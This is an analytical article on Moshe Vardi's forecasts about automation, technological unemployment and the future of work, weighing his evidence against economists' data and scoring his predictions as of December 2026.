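# Moshe Vardi on AI, automation and the future of work

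## Who is Moshe Vardi, and what did Vardi warn about in 2015 and 2016?

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Houston who has warned since 2012 that machines may take over most of the work people do for a living. His field is automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs draw conclusions using logic. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he described almost fifty years of research on mechanizing reasoning, part of which gave engineers a way to prove that computer systems work correctly. He began writing about society later, more or less by accident. In the early 2000s he chaired a study that concluded American software work would not all move to India. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing, then asked him to edit its magazine, *Communications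 of the ACM*. He took over in 2008 and stayed for about a decade. The job included writing editorials, which led him to think about how computing affects society.

### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Vardi fears what economists call technological unemployment, the job loss that happens when machines replace workers faster than new work appears for them. Machines have destroyed jobs since the start of the Industrial Revolution, but new jobs have kept appearing.

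Two schools disagree about whether that will go on, and Vardi described both in *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (2016), an article based on a talk he gave at Oxford in December 2015. People who call themselves neo-Luddites hold that machines have become smart enough to run without unskilled labor. Neoclassical economists expect displaced workers to find other jobs. For their view, Vardi cited the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who held that the adjustment may be long but that the prediction has by and large come true. Vardi leaned towards the pessimists. His April 2016 essay *Are robots taking our jobs?*, in Communications of the ACM, opens with a pot of water on a stove, which only gets hotter for a while and then boils. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a long-standing pattern will continue, but it gives no reason to think this one is about to end.

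Vardi distrusted the usual unemployment rate because it counts only people who are actively looking for a job. Communications of the ACM reported that, at a New York conference in June 2016, he recommended labor-force participation as a better guide. This is the share of a population that has a job or is looking for one. He also described labor-market polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks. He had written a column about the middle class in February 2015. Polanyi's paradox, named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, explains part of this polarization. People can do many things they cannot explain, which makes those things hard to program. For example, much of a clerk's routine can be written down in a manual, but a busboy cannot write down how he clears a table.

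Augmentation is technology that helps a person do a task rather than replacing them. In the conversation with Shapira, Vardi gave a pair of glasses as an example and complained that AI researchers have concentrated on replacement instead. In his warnings of 2015 and 2016, Vardi was thinking of driverless cars and warehouse robots, not generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request.

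### The forecast for 2045

Vardi's forecast about jobs began as the closing part of an article on the computing pioneer Alan Turing that The Atlantic had asked him to write. The editor liked only that part, Vardi recalled in *A World Without Work*, an interview for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The resulting article, *The Consequences Of Machine Intelligence* (reprinted on the blog Freethought Manifesto), came out in October 2012 and drew 50,000 hits in three months, while his scientific papers had taken about 37 years to collect 37,000 citations.

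In it Vardi wrote that by 2045 machines would be able to do "a very significant fraction" of human work, if not all of it. He gave no calculation for the year, which is also when the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Vardi mentions Kurzweil's date a few paragraphs earlier but places Kurzweil's followers outside the mainstream. He supported his own prediction with the trend of the past fifty years and a remark by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Simon's full sentence predicted this within twenty years, but Vardi's quotation leaves out the deadline.

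When Steven Cherry (2013) read the forecast back to him on an IEEE Spectrum podcast that January, Vardi added an order of events. Routine jobs would go first: factory work, supermarket checkouts, warehouses, and much of driving within two decades. Jobs that need human contact were a long way off, and he named salespeople who make cold calls as an example. (In October 2026 he conceded to Avi Blizovsky, in the Hebrew interview *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that events had not followed the order he expected.)

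Vardi's 2015 essay *The Future of Work*, written for a Stanford center's project on the subject, makes a slightly more modest forecast for the same year, covering only "much of the work" that people can do. But in the next sentence Vardi asks what humans will do if machines can do *almost any* work. His 2012 essay also moves from a forecast about a large part of human work to a question about nearly all of it.

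In February 2016, ahead of the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Vardi said that a time was approaching when machines would outperform humans at "almost any task". He gave no date in that sentence, but Rice University's press office did in *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), which said within 30 years and replaced "almost any task" with "almost any job". The change matters because a job consists of many tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them may leave a person employed to do the rest. In late 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) drew the same distinction, describing AI as poised to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

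Vardi no longer made an exception for human contact either. At the same meeting, he said it was hard to think of any job that would be safe, and asked whether anyone would bet against sex robots. Yet he also told reporters that there would always be some need for human work.

### How a question about unemployment became a prediction

Rice's press release includes the question "Can the global economy adapt to greater than 50 percent unemployment?" in the press office's own prose, not as a quotation from Vardi. Jean-Louis Santini (2016) attributes the question to Vardi in *Intelligent robots threaten millions of jobs*, a report for the news agency AFP.

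Other outlets dropped the question mark. Gizmodo Australia reported Vardi's "prediction" that unemployment would be close to 50 percent, and TechRadar ran the headline *AI will take the jobs of half the world's population by 2045*. The business papers were more cautious. Clive Cookson's report for the Financial Times (2016) used "threaten" in its title, *AI and robots threaten to unleash mass unemployment, scientists warn*, and Claire Zillman (2016) used "could" in hers, *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*.

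At least one error in the coverage understated Vardi's warning. Santini wrote for AFP that, by Vardi's calculation, 10 percent of driving jobs in the United States could disappear. Cookson and Zillman both report him saying that about 10 percent of *all* American jobs involve driving and that most of those will go, which is a much larger loss. He told ASME the same thing.

Vardi did little to correct the 50 percent figure. When ASME's interviewer told him he had written that unemployment might go that high, he went straight on to discuss driverless cars. That September he came close to making the forecast himself, saying in Rice University's *Is Labor Day an endangered holiday?* (2016) that young adults then entering the workforce "could" spend up to half of their prime working years in a society where most people don't work.

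The claim that most people would not be working is much weaker than a claim of 50 percent unemployment. According to the same release, participation stood at 62 percent, so 38 percent of the population was already outside the labor force. If employment fell by twelve percentage points or less, most people would not be working. Unemployment of 50 percent, with participation unchanged, would leave only 31 percent of the population in jobs. Vardi and the Rice press office used the two claims interchangeably, so the confusion is hard to blame on reporters alone.

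### From capable machines to mass unemployment

Suppose the forecast about capability is right. Mass unemployment and hardship do not follow from it directly. Written out, the argument needs four claims:

1. Machines become able to do most of the work that people do.
2. Firms find the machines cheaper than people.
3. New tasks for people do not appear fast enough to employ those who lost their jobs.
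4. People's incomes depend on their jobs, so those without jobs lose their living.

Vardi mostly defended the claim about capability. In the article from the Oxford talk, he argued that humans are themselves intelligent biological machines, so it is hard to maintain that intelligent machines are impossible. He then listed milestones: IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, self-driving vehicles crossed a desert course in 2005 and an urban one in 2007, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. His best example against the doubters is in the 2015 essay. In 2004 economists argued that driving was unlikely to be automated soon, and a year later a Stanford car drove more than 100 miles of unrehearsed desert trail. All this supports the view that machines will keep getting more capable, but it gives much less support to the 2045 date.

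Vardi mostly assumed that machines would be cheaper, and told Cherry that the price of robots was going to fall. But he also gave a counterexample. He told the New York audience that clearing tables in a restaurant takes awareness of the surroundings, dexterity and a good grip, so a robot that could do it would be very expensive, while a busboy earns the minimum wage. Nobody would build such a robot. Low wages can therefore protect some jobs from automation. Cost has since become a central objection to forecasts of this kind. Neil Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argued that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what a demonstration suggests it can do. If so, a forecast of when AI will be able to do a job gives at most the earliest date when people could lose that job.

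Vardi had arguments about whether new work will appear, but no settled answer. In 2012 he wrote that machines used to compete with human brawn and now compete with the brain as well, leaving workers nowhere to retreat to. By 2016 he was citing a statistic that only 0.5 percent of the American labor force in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000. He also used a fable in which two horses discuss the motor car around 1900 and one trusts that new jobs for horses will turn up, though horse employment peaked in 1915.

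The statistic and the comparison with horses are both weaker than they look. The statistic counts only new industries, so it misses new kinds of jobs in old ones, such as those in hospitals or banks. Horses, unlike workers, could not retrain, start a business or vote. Vardi seems to have known that the matter was open. When ASME asked him whether technology creates as many jobs as it destroys, he replied that "No one really knows", and that the historical pattern might be an economic law or a trend that ends.

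Vardi treated the dependence of incomes on jobs as a fact about present institutions. Governments could in principle pay people who have no work, and he mentioned a basic income to ASME as "one proposal". But he doubted whether societies would have enough time to adapt. By his estimate, they took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the Industrial Revolution, and they would have to adjust to automation within a few decades.

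### Work and the good life

Vardi's second worry was a life of leisure, which he did not want even if all the economic problems went away. When he asked what humans would do, people often answered that they would enjoy their leisure. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes had imagined that by 2030 most people would work only 15 hours a week. Vardi doubted in 2012 that even those 15 hours would be needed.

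The 2015 essay explains why. In such a society, a few people might own a great deal while many own little and live on government subsidies, which reminded Vardi of *panem et circenses*, the free bread and entertainment of ancient Rome. Inequality is only part of his objection. He also believes that work is essential to human well-being, though he states this as a belief and gives no evidence for it.

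He instead offers a reading of the Garden of Eden. In the book of Genesis, God punishes Adam for eating from the Tree of Knowledge by making him work for his bread. Vardi suggests that before the expulsion, when Adam and Eve had food without effort, they were no better than apes. Afterwards they had to work, but they also had knowledge, which humans used to hunt, master fire, invent agriculture and eventually start the Industrial Revolution. Full automation would cancel the punishment, and Vardi asks whether people could then be happy back in the garden. He also asks what would drive human progress once toil was gone, since much of it came from the wish to lighten toil. He ends by asking whether people can have *eudaimonia*, the Greek philosophers' word for a flourishing life, without work, and leaves the question open.

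An obvious reply to Vardi is that people can find purpose outside paid work. One reader who commented under Rice's press release planned to dig the garden, brew beer and take college classes. Vardi's own story supports this reply, because nobody paid the first humans to hunt or to master fire. At most, Eden suggests that people need effort and difficulty, and a wage is only one way to get people to make an effort.

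Vardi answered this in his 2026 interview with Shapira by pointing to what people without jobs do now. He said that women without paid jobs usually do unpaid work, looking after someone young or old, while men of prime working age without jobs very often play video games. He called the idea that the jobless would turn to poetry and art "incredibly naive", and added that machines will be better at video games too.

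Half of this evidence favors Vardi's critics, since caring for a child or a parent is the kind of unpaid purpose they have in mind. The half about men fits their view less well, but it comes from a society in which most other men have jobs. Being out of work there often means being poor, ill or ashamed, and any of these could keep a man at a screen. We can infer little from it about how men would live if few of their neighbors had jobs either and everyone had enough money. It also matters little that machines will win at video games. Later in the same conversation, Vardi observed that people who want to climb Kilimanjaro do not want a robot to carry them up. By then he was defending challenge, which is easier to defend than employment. The jobless men are still a problem for anyone who assumes that people with free time and no boss will seek out challenges.

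## What evidence did Vardi give that automation was already harming workers?

Vardi took much of his evidence from economists who were less worried than he was. In August 2014 David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that journalists and experts were overstating how far machines replace people. The press reported the talk with relief. Vardi read the paper behind the talk and argued in his February 2015 column for Communications of the ACM that the relief was premature.

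### David Autor's case and Vardi's bet against it

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor used Polanyi's paradox to explain why computers had taken over routine work but not the problem-solving of managers and professionals, or hands-on jobs such as cleaning and home care. He added that automating part of a job often makes the rest of it more valuable. Excavators replace a great deal of shoveling, but a building site still produces nothing without workers. A worker who can drive an excavator gets far more done in a day, though one who can only shovel loses out.

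Vardi accepted most of this. He wrote that a major displacement of human labor was unlikely in the near term, "say, the next 10 years". But Autor had also pointed out that computer scientists were trying to get around Polanyi's paradox by building machines that learn from human examples. Vardi thought it risky to bet that they would not succeed within 50 years. He wrote that his own bet was "on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment".

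Vardi thought automation was already harming workers by polarizing the job market. Autor had found that the share of Americans in middle-paid work (sales, office work, production and machine operation) fell from 60 percent in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. The share of middle-paid jobs also fell in 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010, by amounts ranging from about 5 percentage points in Portugal to 15 in Ireland. A year before the headlines about mass unemployment, Vardi concluded that the middle class was shrinking and that the gap in income and wealth was growing as a result.

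However, a job category's share of employment can fall while the number of people in it grows. Vardi wrote that information technology was "destroying wide swaths" of routine jobs. According to Autor, the number of people in those middle-skill jobs rose in almost every period he measured between 1979 and 2007, but more slowly than total employment. The large drops in number, of 5 to 15 percent, came between 2007 and 2012, when the United States went through its worst recession since the 1930s.

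Autor's wage data give Vardi better support. After 2000, low-paid service jobs grew in number while their pay mostly fell. Autor's "strong hunch" was that people who could no longer get middle-skill jobs were crowding into this service work. If so, automation can hurt workers even in jobs that no machine can do, and this harm will not show up in the unemployment rate.

### The great decoupling

Vardi broadened his case in two 2016 essays. The April essay with the pot of water also appeared on the World Economic Forum's site as *Will robots take our jobs?*, and the article based on his Oxford talk appeared in the mathematics magazine *Plus* in May. Both rely on a pattern that the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had described. For about three decades after the Second World War, American productivity, economic output, employment and incomes rose together. From around 1980,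 productivity and output kept rising, while private employment and median household income flattened. Vardi called this the great decoupling.

His main evidence in the April essay was:

- Manufacturing output was at a record high, but manufacturing employment was lower than in the late 1940s.
- Wages of private-sector workers below supervisor level had stagnated since the late 1960s, and wages had been shrinking relative to the whole economy since 1970.
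- Labor-force participation had been falling since the late 1990s.

Labor force participation is an imprecise measure, because it also falls when a population ages and more people retire. Vardi gave a better figure, for an age group in which few men have retired. He told Tucker Davey in a 2017 interview for the Future of Life Institute that one in five American men aged 25 to 54 without a college education was not working.

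The dates are a bigger problem for Vardi's argument. Wages stalled around 1970, household incomes flattened in the 1980s, and labor force participation began to fall in the late 1990s. Automation might have affected pay first and jobs later, but Vardi did not explain why a single cause would take thirty years to show up in all three.

In April 2016, Vardi wrote that economists find it easier to agree on data than on causality, and he named globalization, deregulation and the decline of unions as possible factors besides technology. To show that technology mattered, he cited a 2014 poll of leading academic economists, in which 43 percent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages and 28 percent disagreed.

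Vardi left out the poll's other question, reported by Autor, on which 88 percent agreed that automation had *not* historically reduced employment in the United States. The two answers are compatible, since machines can hold down pay without reducing the number of jobs. But together they support only Vardi's claim about wages, and they count against any suggestion that economists thought automation had historically caused unemployment.

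Vardi had dropped his earlier caution by 2017, when he wrote in the abstract of his talk *Humans, Machines, and Work: The Future is Now* that "technology has been hurting working Americans for the past 40 years".

### Machines or imports?

At the New York conference in June 2016, Vardi said that output per production worker had doubled in twenty years, so manufacturers "need about half the number of employees", according to Communications of the ACM. They would need half as many only if output had stayed the same, but Vardi had just told the audience that it was at a record high.

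The number of workers equals total output divided by output per worker. Suppose a factory sector employs 100 people who make 100 units. If output rises by 50 percent and output per worker doubles, the sector makes 150 units at two per worker. That takes 75 people, so employment falls by 25 percent rather than by half. If output had also doubled, employment would have stayed at 100.

The calculation is correct whatever caused the job losses, so it doesn't show whether machines or imports were to blame. Suppose Americans doubled their purchases of factory goods over the same period, from 100 units to 200, and foreign factories supplied the 50 that American factories didn't make. We could blame imports for the 25 lost jobs, because American factories would have kept all 100 workers if they had made all 200 units. We could equally blame machines, because making 150 units at the old productivity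 would have taken 150 workers.

Imports can also raise productivity by themselves. If two factories have 100 workers each, and one makes 300 units while the other makes 100, the average is two units per worker. If foreign competition closes the weaker factory, the average rises to three without any new machines.

Vardi wrote in Plus that American manufacturing jobs had not simply gone to countries like China, because China had recently been losing manufacturing jobs too. This is a good reason to think that factories everywhere were coming to need fewer workers. But imports could still have contributed to American job losses, since a Chinese factory that needs fewer workers can sell more cheaply and win orders away from an American one.

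Economists found that both Chinese imports and industrial robots reduced employment. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American localities with different levels of exposure to Chinese imports. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to those imports. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made a similar comparison for industrial robots and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Their study leaves out software and other machinery, but it supports Vardi's view that machines were already putting some Americans out of work.

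It may not be possible to divide the blame neatly, because a job lost to a supplier in Shenzhen may have depended on both container shipping and computers. Autor noted in his 2014 paper that better communications technology made it easier for firms to move production abroad, and that foreign competition then weakened the unions.

### The Rice conference

These disagreements became public on December 5 and 6, 2016, when Vardi chaired a conference at Rice called "Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work". *Rice to Host Conference on Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (Harsha, 2016) described its subject as the effect of information technology on labor markets over the next 25 years, including what skills people would need and what to do for those left out. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in North America, co-sponsored it. According to the association's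 account, *De Lange Conference on Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (2016), the aim was to understand the effects in advance instead of reviewing them later.

*Who Decides the Future of Work?*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the technologists were mostly optimistic. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described service robots that complement what people do. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, called some fears of AI irrational and expected more jobs, at least for people with enough education.

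The economist Lawrence Mishel, president of the Economic Policy Institute, also objected, saying that technology had "little to do with wage stagnation, especially in the 2000s". He blamed policy choices such as weaker labor standards and the erosion of collective bargaining. He also asked why unemployment had not been growing for 150 years, or even for the last ten, if technology was going to eliminate jobs. Vardi's point about participation addresses only the last ten years.

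Richard Freeman of Harvard thought robots were "more of an income problem than an employment problem". Whether you gain or lose from a robot that does your job depends on whether you own it. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, said there was no historical evidence that technology causes long-term unemployment. He distinguished new ways of making things, which can make workers redundant, from new products, which create jobs nobody had imagined.

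Other scholars objected to treating automation as something that simply happens. Diane Bailey, who studies technology and work at the University of Texas, said that people choose which technologies to build. Advocates justify self-driving cars by the lives they would save, but most road deaths happen outside the United States and the American toll was already declining, so she wondered whether the cars were "fixing a problem that was fixing itself". Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, pointed to harms that job counts miss, such as an old person no longer seeing a driver because their meal arrives by drone.

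Vardi was therefore in a small minority at his own conference. He was gloomier than the other technologists, and he blamed automation for the loss of factory jobs more firmly than the economists did. Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, came closest to him. Levy said that technology and Chinese trade were hitting many of the same occupations, and that a rapid spread of computers at work would have the same social and political effects as the rapid growth of Chinese imports. He added that in most cases no tariff could slow the technology. On this view, the dispute about the past matters less, because even if imports did most of the damage, their effects give some idea of what fast automation would do.

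### The Washington summit

Vardi also wanted to reach policymakers. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale technological risks, recommended a $69,000 grant for a one-day summit in Washington. According to the project summary in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (2016), the summit would offer an informed alternative to the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media. Vardi first proposed the event in 2015, before his own remarks led to several such accounts.

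Vardi postponed the summit twice. In slides from January 2017, he explained that Washington had been busy with the presidential election and gave "Democrats vs Republicans" as the second reason. He also asked whether people now accepted that automation was hurting workers. If they did, the summit could focus on policy instead of having to start with the evidence of harm.

The summit took place on December 12, 2017. The program in the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) lists a morning on "The Challenge" and an afternoon on "Policy Response". Speakers included McAfee, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Michael Hicks of Ball State University, who spoke on both automation and trade. Vardi's opening slides, *Summit on Technology and Jobs*, were less balanced. The slide after the chart of factory output and jobs was headed "Driving Force: Automation".

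Vardi said in Rice University's *Rice to co-host technology and jobs summit in D.C. Dec. 12* (2017) that his goal was to "put the issue of technology and jobs on the national agenda". The summit had room for only 150 people and was full a week beforehand. The association later posted videos and slides of the talks on its summit page, but the page has no joint recommendations, and nothing there suggests that the summit led to a change in policy.

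Six months earlier, Davey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, had set out the six issues that the summit was meant to cover:

| Issue | Figures in Davey's article |
|---|---|
| Education and training | 47% of American workers in jobs at high risk of automation; about 100 million new jobs needed if they go |
| Community impact | 8 million manufacturing jobs lost in thirty years; 15 million jobs that involve driving, up to 9% of jobs in the Bronx and Queens |
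| Job polarization | Many factory jobs pay $25 an hour with benefits; the service jobs that replace them often pay $12 without |
| Contingent labor (freelance and short-term work) | One in three workers in 2016, by some estimates |
| Shared prosperity | No figure; the worry is growth that brings neither jobs nor higher incomes |
| Economic concentration | Detroit's top three companies in 1990: worth $65 billion, 1.2 million workers. Silicon Valley's in 2016: worth $1.5 trillion, 190,000 workers |

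### Two figures that need care

The 47 percent figure comes from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated how likely computers were to take over each occupation. Even if that figure is right, it would mean roughly 74 million jobs, not 100 million, since the United States had about 158 million workers in 2022.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, wrote of the estimate that "no such occupational apocalypse has come to pass". Frey and Osborne had put the probability of computerization at 97 percent or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, but employment in that group grew by 19 percent in the seven years after their study's formal publication in 2017.

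This is one group of jobs, and the National Academies' figure appears to count only people at firms that sell accounting services, which would leave out a bookkeeper at a furniture factory. Davey also said the risk applied over "the next decade or two", and the second decade ends in 2033. Still, the example counts strongly against reading the 47 percent as a forecast of jobs lost. Software had been doing payroll and tax returns for decades, yet the number of people in the business doubled between 1990 and 2024. Vardi's more modest 2015 judgment that major displacement was unlikely within ten years fits this evidence much better than the figure in the article about his summit.

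The comparison of Detroit with Silicon Valley is also misleading. By Davey's figures, Silicon Valley's companies had about 146 times as much market value per worker as Detroit's, but market value reflects the profits investors expect in future, not how much a company produces today.

Minter (2015), in *Hyperscale Business and the Stat of the Day*, quotes an earlier version of this comparison by McKinsey researchers that includes sales. Detroit's three carmakers took in $250 billion in 1990 with 1.2 million employees, and Silicon Valley's top three took in $247 billion in 2014 with 137,000. The Silicon Valley companies therefore had about nine times as much revenue per worker, or about five times after allowing for inflation. So Vardi was right that the new giants employ few people for their size, but the gap is far smaller when size is measured by revenue instead of market value. Headcounts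 also omit people who work for the companies' suppliers and people employed elsewhere because of spending by the companies' customers and shareholders.

### How long did the last adjustment take?

One of Vardi's arguments about harm does not depend on these numbers. Even Rogoff, whom Vardi had cited as an example of the optimists, acknowledged the possibility of "a long period of painful adjustment" in *King Ludd is Still Dead*, published by Project Syndicate. Vardi replied in September 2017 with *What the Industrial Revolution really tells us about the future of automation*, published in The Conversation. He agreed about a long and painful adjustment, and asked whether economists were in effect telling people not to worry because things would get better in a century or two.

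This position is stronger than the forecast for 2045 because it holds even if new jobs come. A weaver who loses his trade at forty gains little if his great-grandchildren find work in offices. There is good evidence that the gains were slow to reach ordinary people. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, quotes an Economist article reporting that death rates in almost all British cities were no better in the 1860s than in the 1850s, and that life expectancy in Liverpool fell to 25.

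Vardi's own evidence was more dramatic but less convincing. He wrote that the aftermath of the Industrial Revolution included two Communist revolutions with a death toll approaching 100 million. A Spanish translation, *Lo que la Revolución Industrial realmente nos dice sobre el futuro*, gives the toll as 30 million. But Russia and China were still mostly peasant countries when their revolutions began, and war and famine contributed heavily to both. Britain industrialized first and had no such revolution, which suggests that machines alone don't lead to this kind of violence.

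His argument about the welfare state was stronger. He said it brought stability only after the Second World War. Governments had to invent unemployment insurance and public pensions as they went along. They now have both, which is a reason to expect the next adjustment to be less brutal. But the essay warned that automation was now reaching accountants, lawyers and truckers, and poorer countries as well as rich ones, so more people may need that help at once.

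## How did Vardi's view change after ChatGPT, and how have the forecasts held up?

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vardi told the Houston Press that technology had usually been good for professionals and had "only affected working class people". He said automation was now threatening white-collar jobs too. He had named accountants and lawyers as at risk as early as 2017, but in the years between he had mostly described professionals as the winners.

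His columns from 2018 to 2022 ranged from corporate ethics to postgraduate education. In *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, a pre-ChatGPT interview in Communications of the ACM, he said that a polarized labor market had produced a polarized society, and that social media was gasoline on the fire. He also recalled that after a talk on automation, someone asked him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding.

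### One assistant for several people

The Houston Press article gives the example of an administrative assistant who spends part of each day arranging a professor's appointments. Vardi said that once software handles the routine tasks, a business may decide that one assistant can cover several people. Suppose four professors each have an assistant, and scheduling takes half of each assistant's time. If software does the scheduling, the remaining work fills only two full-time jobs, so two of the four assistants are no longer needed, even though the software can't do any assistant's whole job.

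This is a good reply to people who are reassured that AI automates tasks rather than jobs, but it assumes that the amount of other work stays the same. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the same newspaper that such technologies more often transform jobs than replace them.

Radiology turned out the way Stone would expect. According to Chicago Booth Review, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, AI is common in medical imaging, but radiologists are in short supply, partly because an aging population needs more scans.

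Vardi's example works better where the amount of work is roughly fixed. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He treats what the council should do in future as a separate question, and that work could occupy more than ten people.

### Not doomed but "screwed"

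In March 2026 Vardi told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that the next wave of automation would hit low-skill white-collar jobs. Automation had already hit factory workers, and he thought their resentment explained much of current American politics. He asked what would happen when office workers felt the same.

Shapira suggested that AI would surpass the human brain in every economically relevant way around 2030. Vardi was willing to bet money against that. He said researchers disagreed about whether building ever larger language models would be enough. Yann LeCun argues that AI needs a model of the world, and Judea Pearl that it needs to understand cause and effect. But Vardi would "not bet against 2050", and he called 2070 a conservative date. He also said that 2050 was about fifteen years away, when it was actually twenty-four years away, so the year is best read as a rough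 guess.

When asked how likely it was that humanity would be extinct by 2050, Vardi first declined to give a number, then accepted "less than one percent". He put the chance of being "screwed" at 50 percent. He warned that people get such numbers "just out of thin air".

By "screwed" he meant several things:

- **Mass unemployment**, which he said makes him lose sleep.
- **Political resentment**, as white-collar workers lose their jobs and their sense of being valued.
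- **Loss of thinking skills.** Vardi doesn't use AI to write, because he finds out what he thinks by writing. He worries most about young people who may never learn to think hard.
- **Artificial companionship.** A virtual friend never quarrels or breaks a promise, so Vardi calls the result an "ersatz relationship".

He gave one probability for all of this and did not say how much of each outcome the forecast required. AI companions already exist but mass unemployment does not, so two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

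Shapira puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 50 percent. He expects data centers to hold millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human genius, and asked Vardi what would happen if a hacker ordered them to kill everyone. Vardi answered that AI has so far shown no desires of its own, and that people would build in protections, as they had with nuclear weapons. This is a reason to doubt that anyone would manage to give the order, but it doesn't show whether the machines could carry it out, which Shapira asked several times. Vardi did shift a little, saying that he was revising his beliefs as they spoke and now worried about people causing a catastrophe through AI, for example if AI controlled nuclear forces during a crisis between the United States and China.

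### The October 2026 interview

Vardi spoke to Blizovsky in Hebrew on October 4, 2026 (the quotations are translations). He conceded that he had been wrong to expect drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Driverless cars had spread more slowly than he expected, while doctoral students in mathematical fields were already asking him what place they would have. He advised them to "be flexible and nimble". He did not say that their professions would disappear, and he declined to describe life in ten years in any detail, because "the complicated part is us".

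He also feared an investment bubble. He said AI companies were spending enormous sums without a business model that clearly justified them, and that a crash could do serious economic damage. He added that he is no expert on business and relies partly on the financial press. Yet he expects AI to have a much larger effect than the internet, which went on to change commerce and daily life after the dot-com crash.

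A crash in AI investment could also put people out of work without AI replacing any of them. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that heavy investment in AI helped American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026.

### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Standing | Forecast, with the year Vardi made it | Reason or due date |
|---|---|---|
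| Failed | Drivers among the first affected, mathematicians among the last (an earlier view, recalled in 2026) | AI reached research mathematics while driverless cars were still a small service |
| Held | No major displacement of workers within ten years (2015) | No sign of economy-wide job loss from AI |
| Held | Machines will not leave emotional work to people (2016) | AI companions imitate empathy, though human care work continues |
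| Held in part | Automation reaches white-collar work (2017, 2023, 2026) | Weaker hiring of young workers; no comparable gap for experienced ones |
| Not yet due | No human-level AI by 2030 (2026) | 2030 |
| Not yet due | Machines take over much of driving (2013) | 2033 |
| Not yet due | ChatGPT's effects become clear only after 10 to 15 years (2023) | 2033 to 2038 |
| Not yet due | Most people don't work (2016) | About 2034 |
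| Not yet due | Machines can do much or nearly all of human work (2012, 2015) | 2045 |
| No date | A damaging AI bubble bursts (2026) | |
| Too vague to score | A 50 percent chance that we are "screwed" (2026) | |

The date of 2034 comes from Vardi's Labor Day remark in 2016 that new workers could spend up to half of their prime years in a society where most people don't work. Someone who was 22 that year would be in their prime working years, ages 25 to 54, from 2019 to about 2049. To spend half of those years in such a society, they would need it to begin by about 2034. Vardi said only that this "could" happen, but 2034 is the earliest date that anyone can attach to his forecast of mass joblessness, eleven years before 2045.

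### Drivers and mathematicians

Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now gives more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. In an article on Vardi's summit, Davey put the number of American jobs that involve driving at 15 million.

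On ordinary streets, safety is no longer the main objection. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study covered about 50 million miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. Unusual situations are harder for the cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

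Mathematics moved much faster. On November 20, less than seven weeks after Vardi's interview with Blizovsky, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, as of early December, as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

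One likely reason for the reversal is that mistakes do more harm in driving than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt hurts nobody, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds. A self-driving car has to handle each road closure correctly the first time. It also needs regulatory approval, which theorem proving does not.

The proofs weaken one of Vardi's reasons for doubting the 2030 date, that progress might be slowing. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's and Pearl's objections, because a proof requires no knowledge of how traffic cones and police cars behave.

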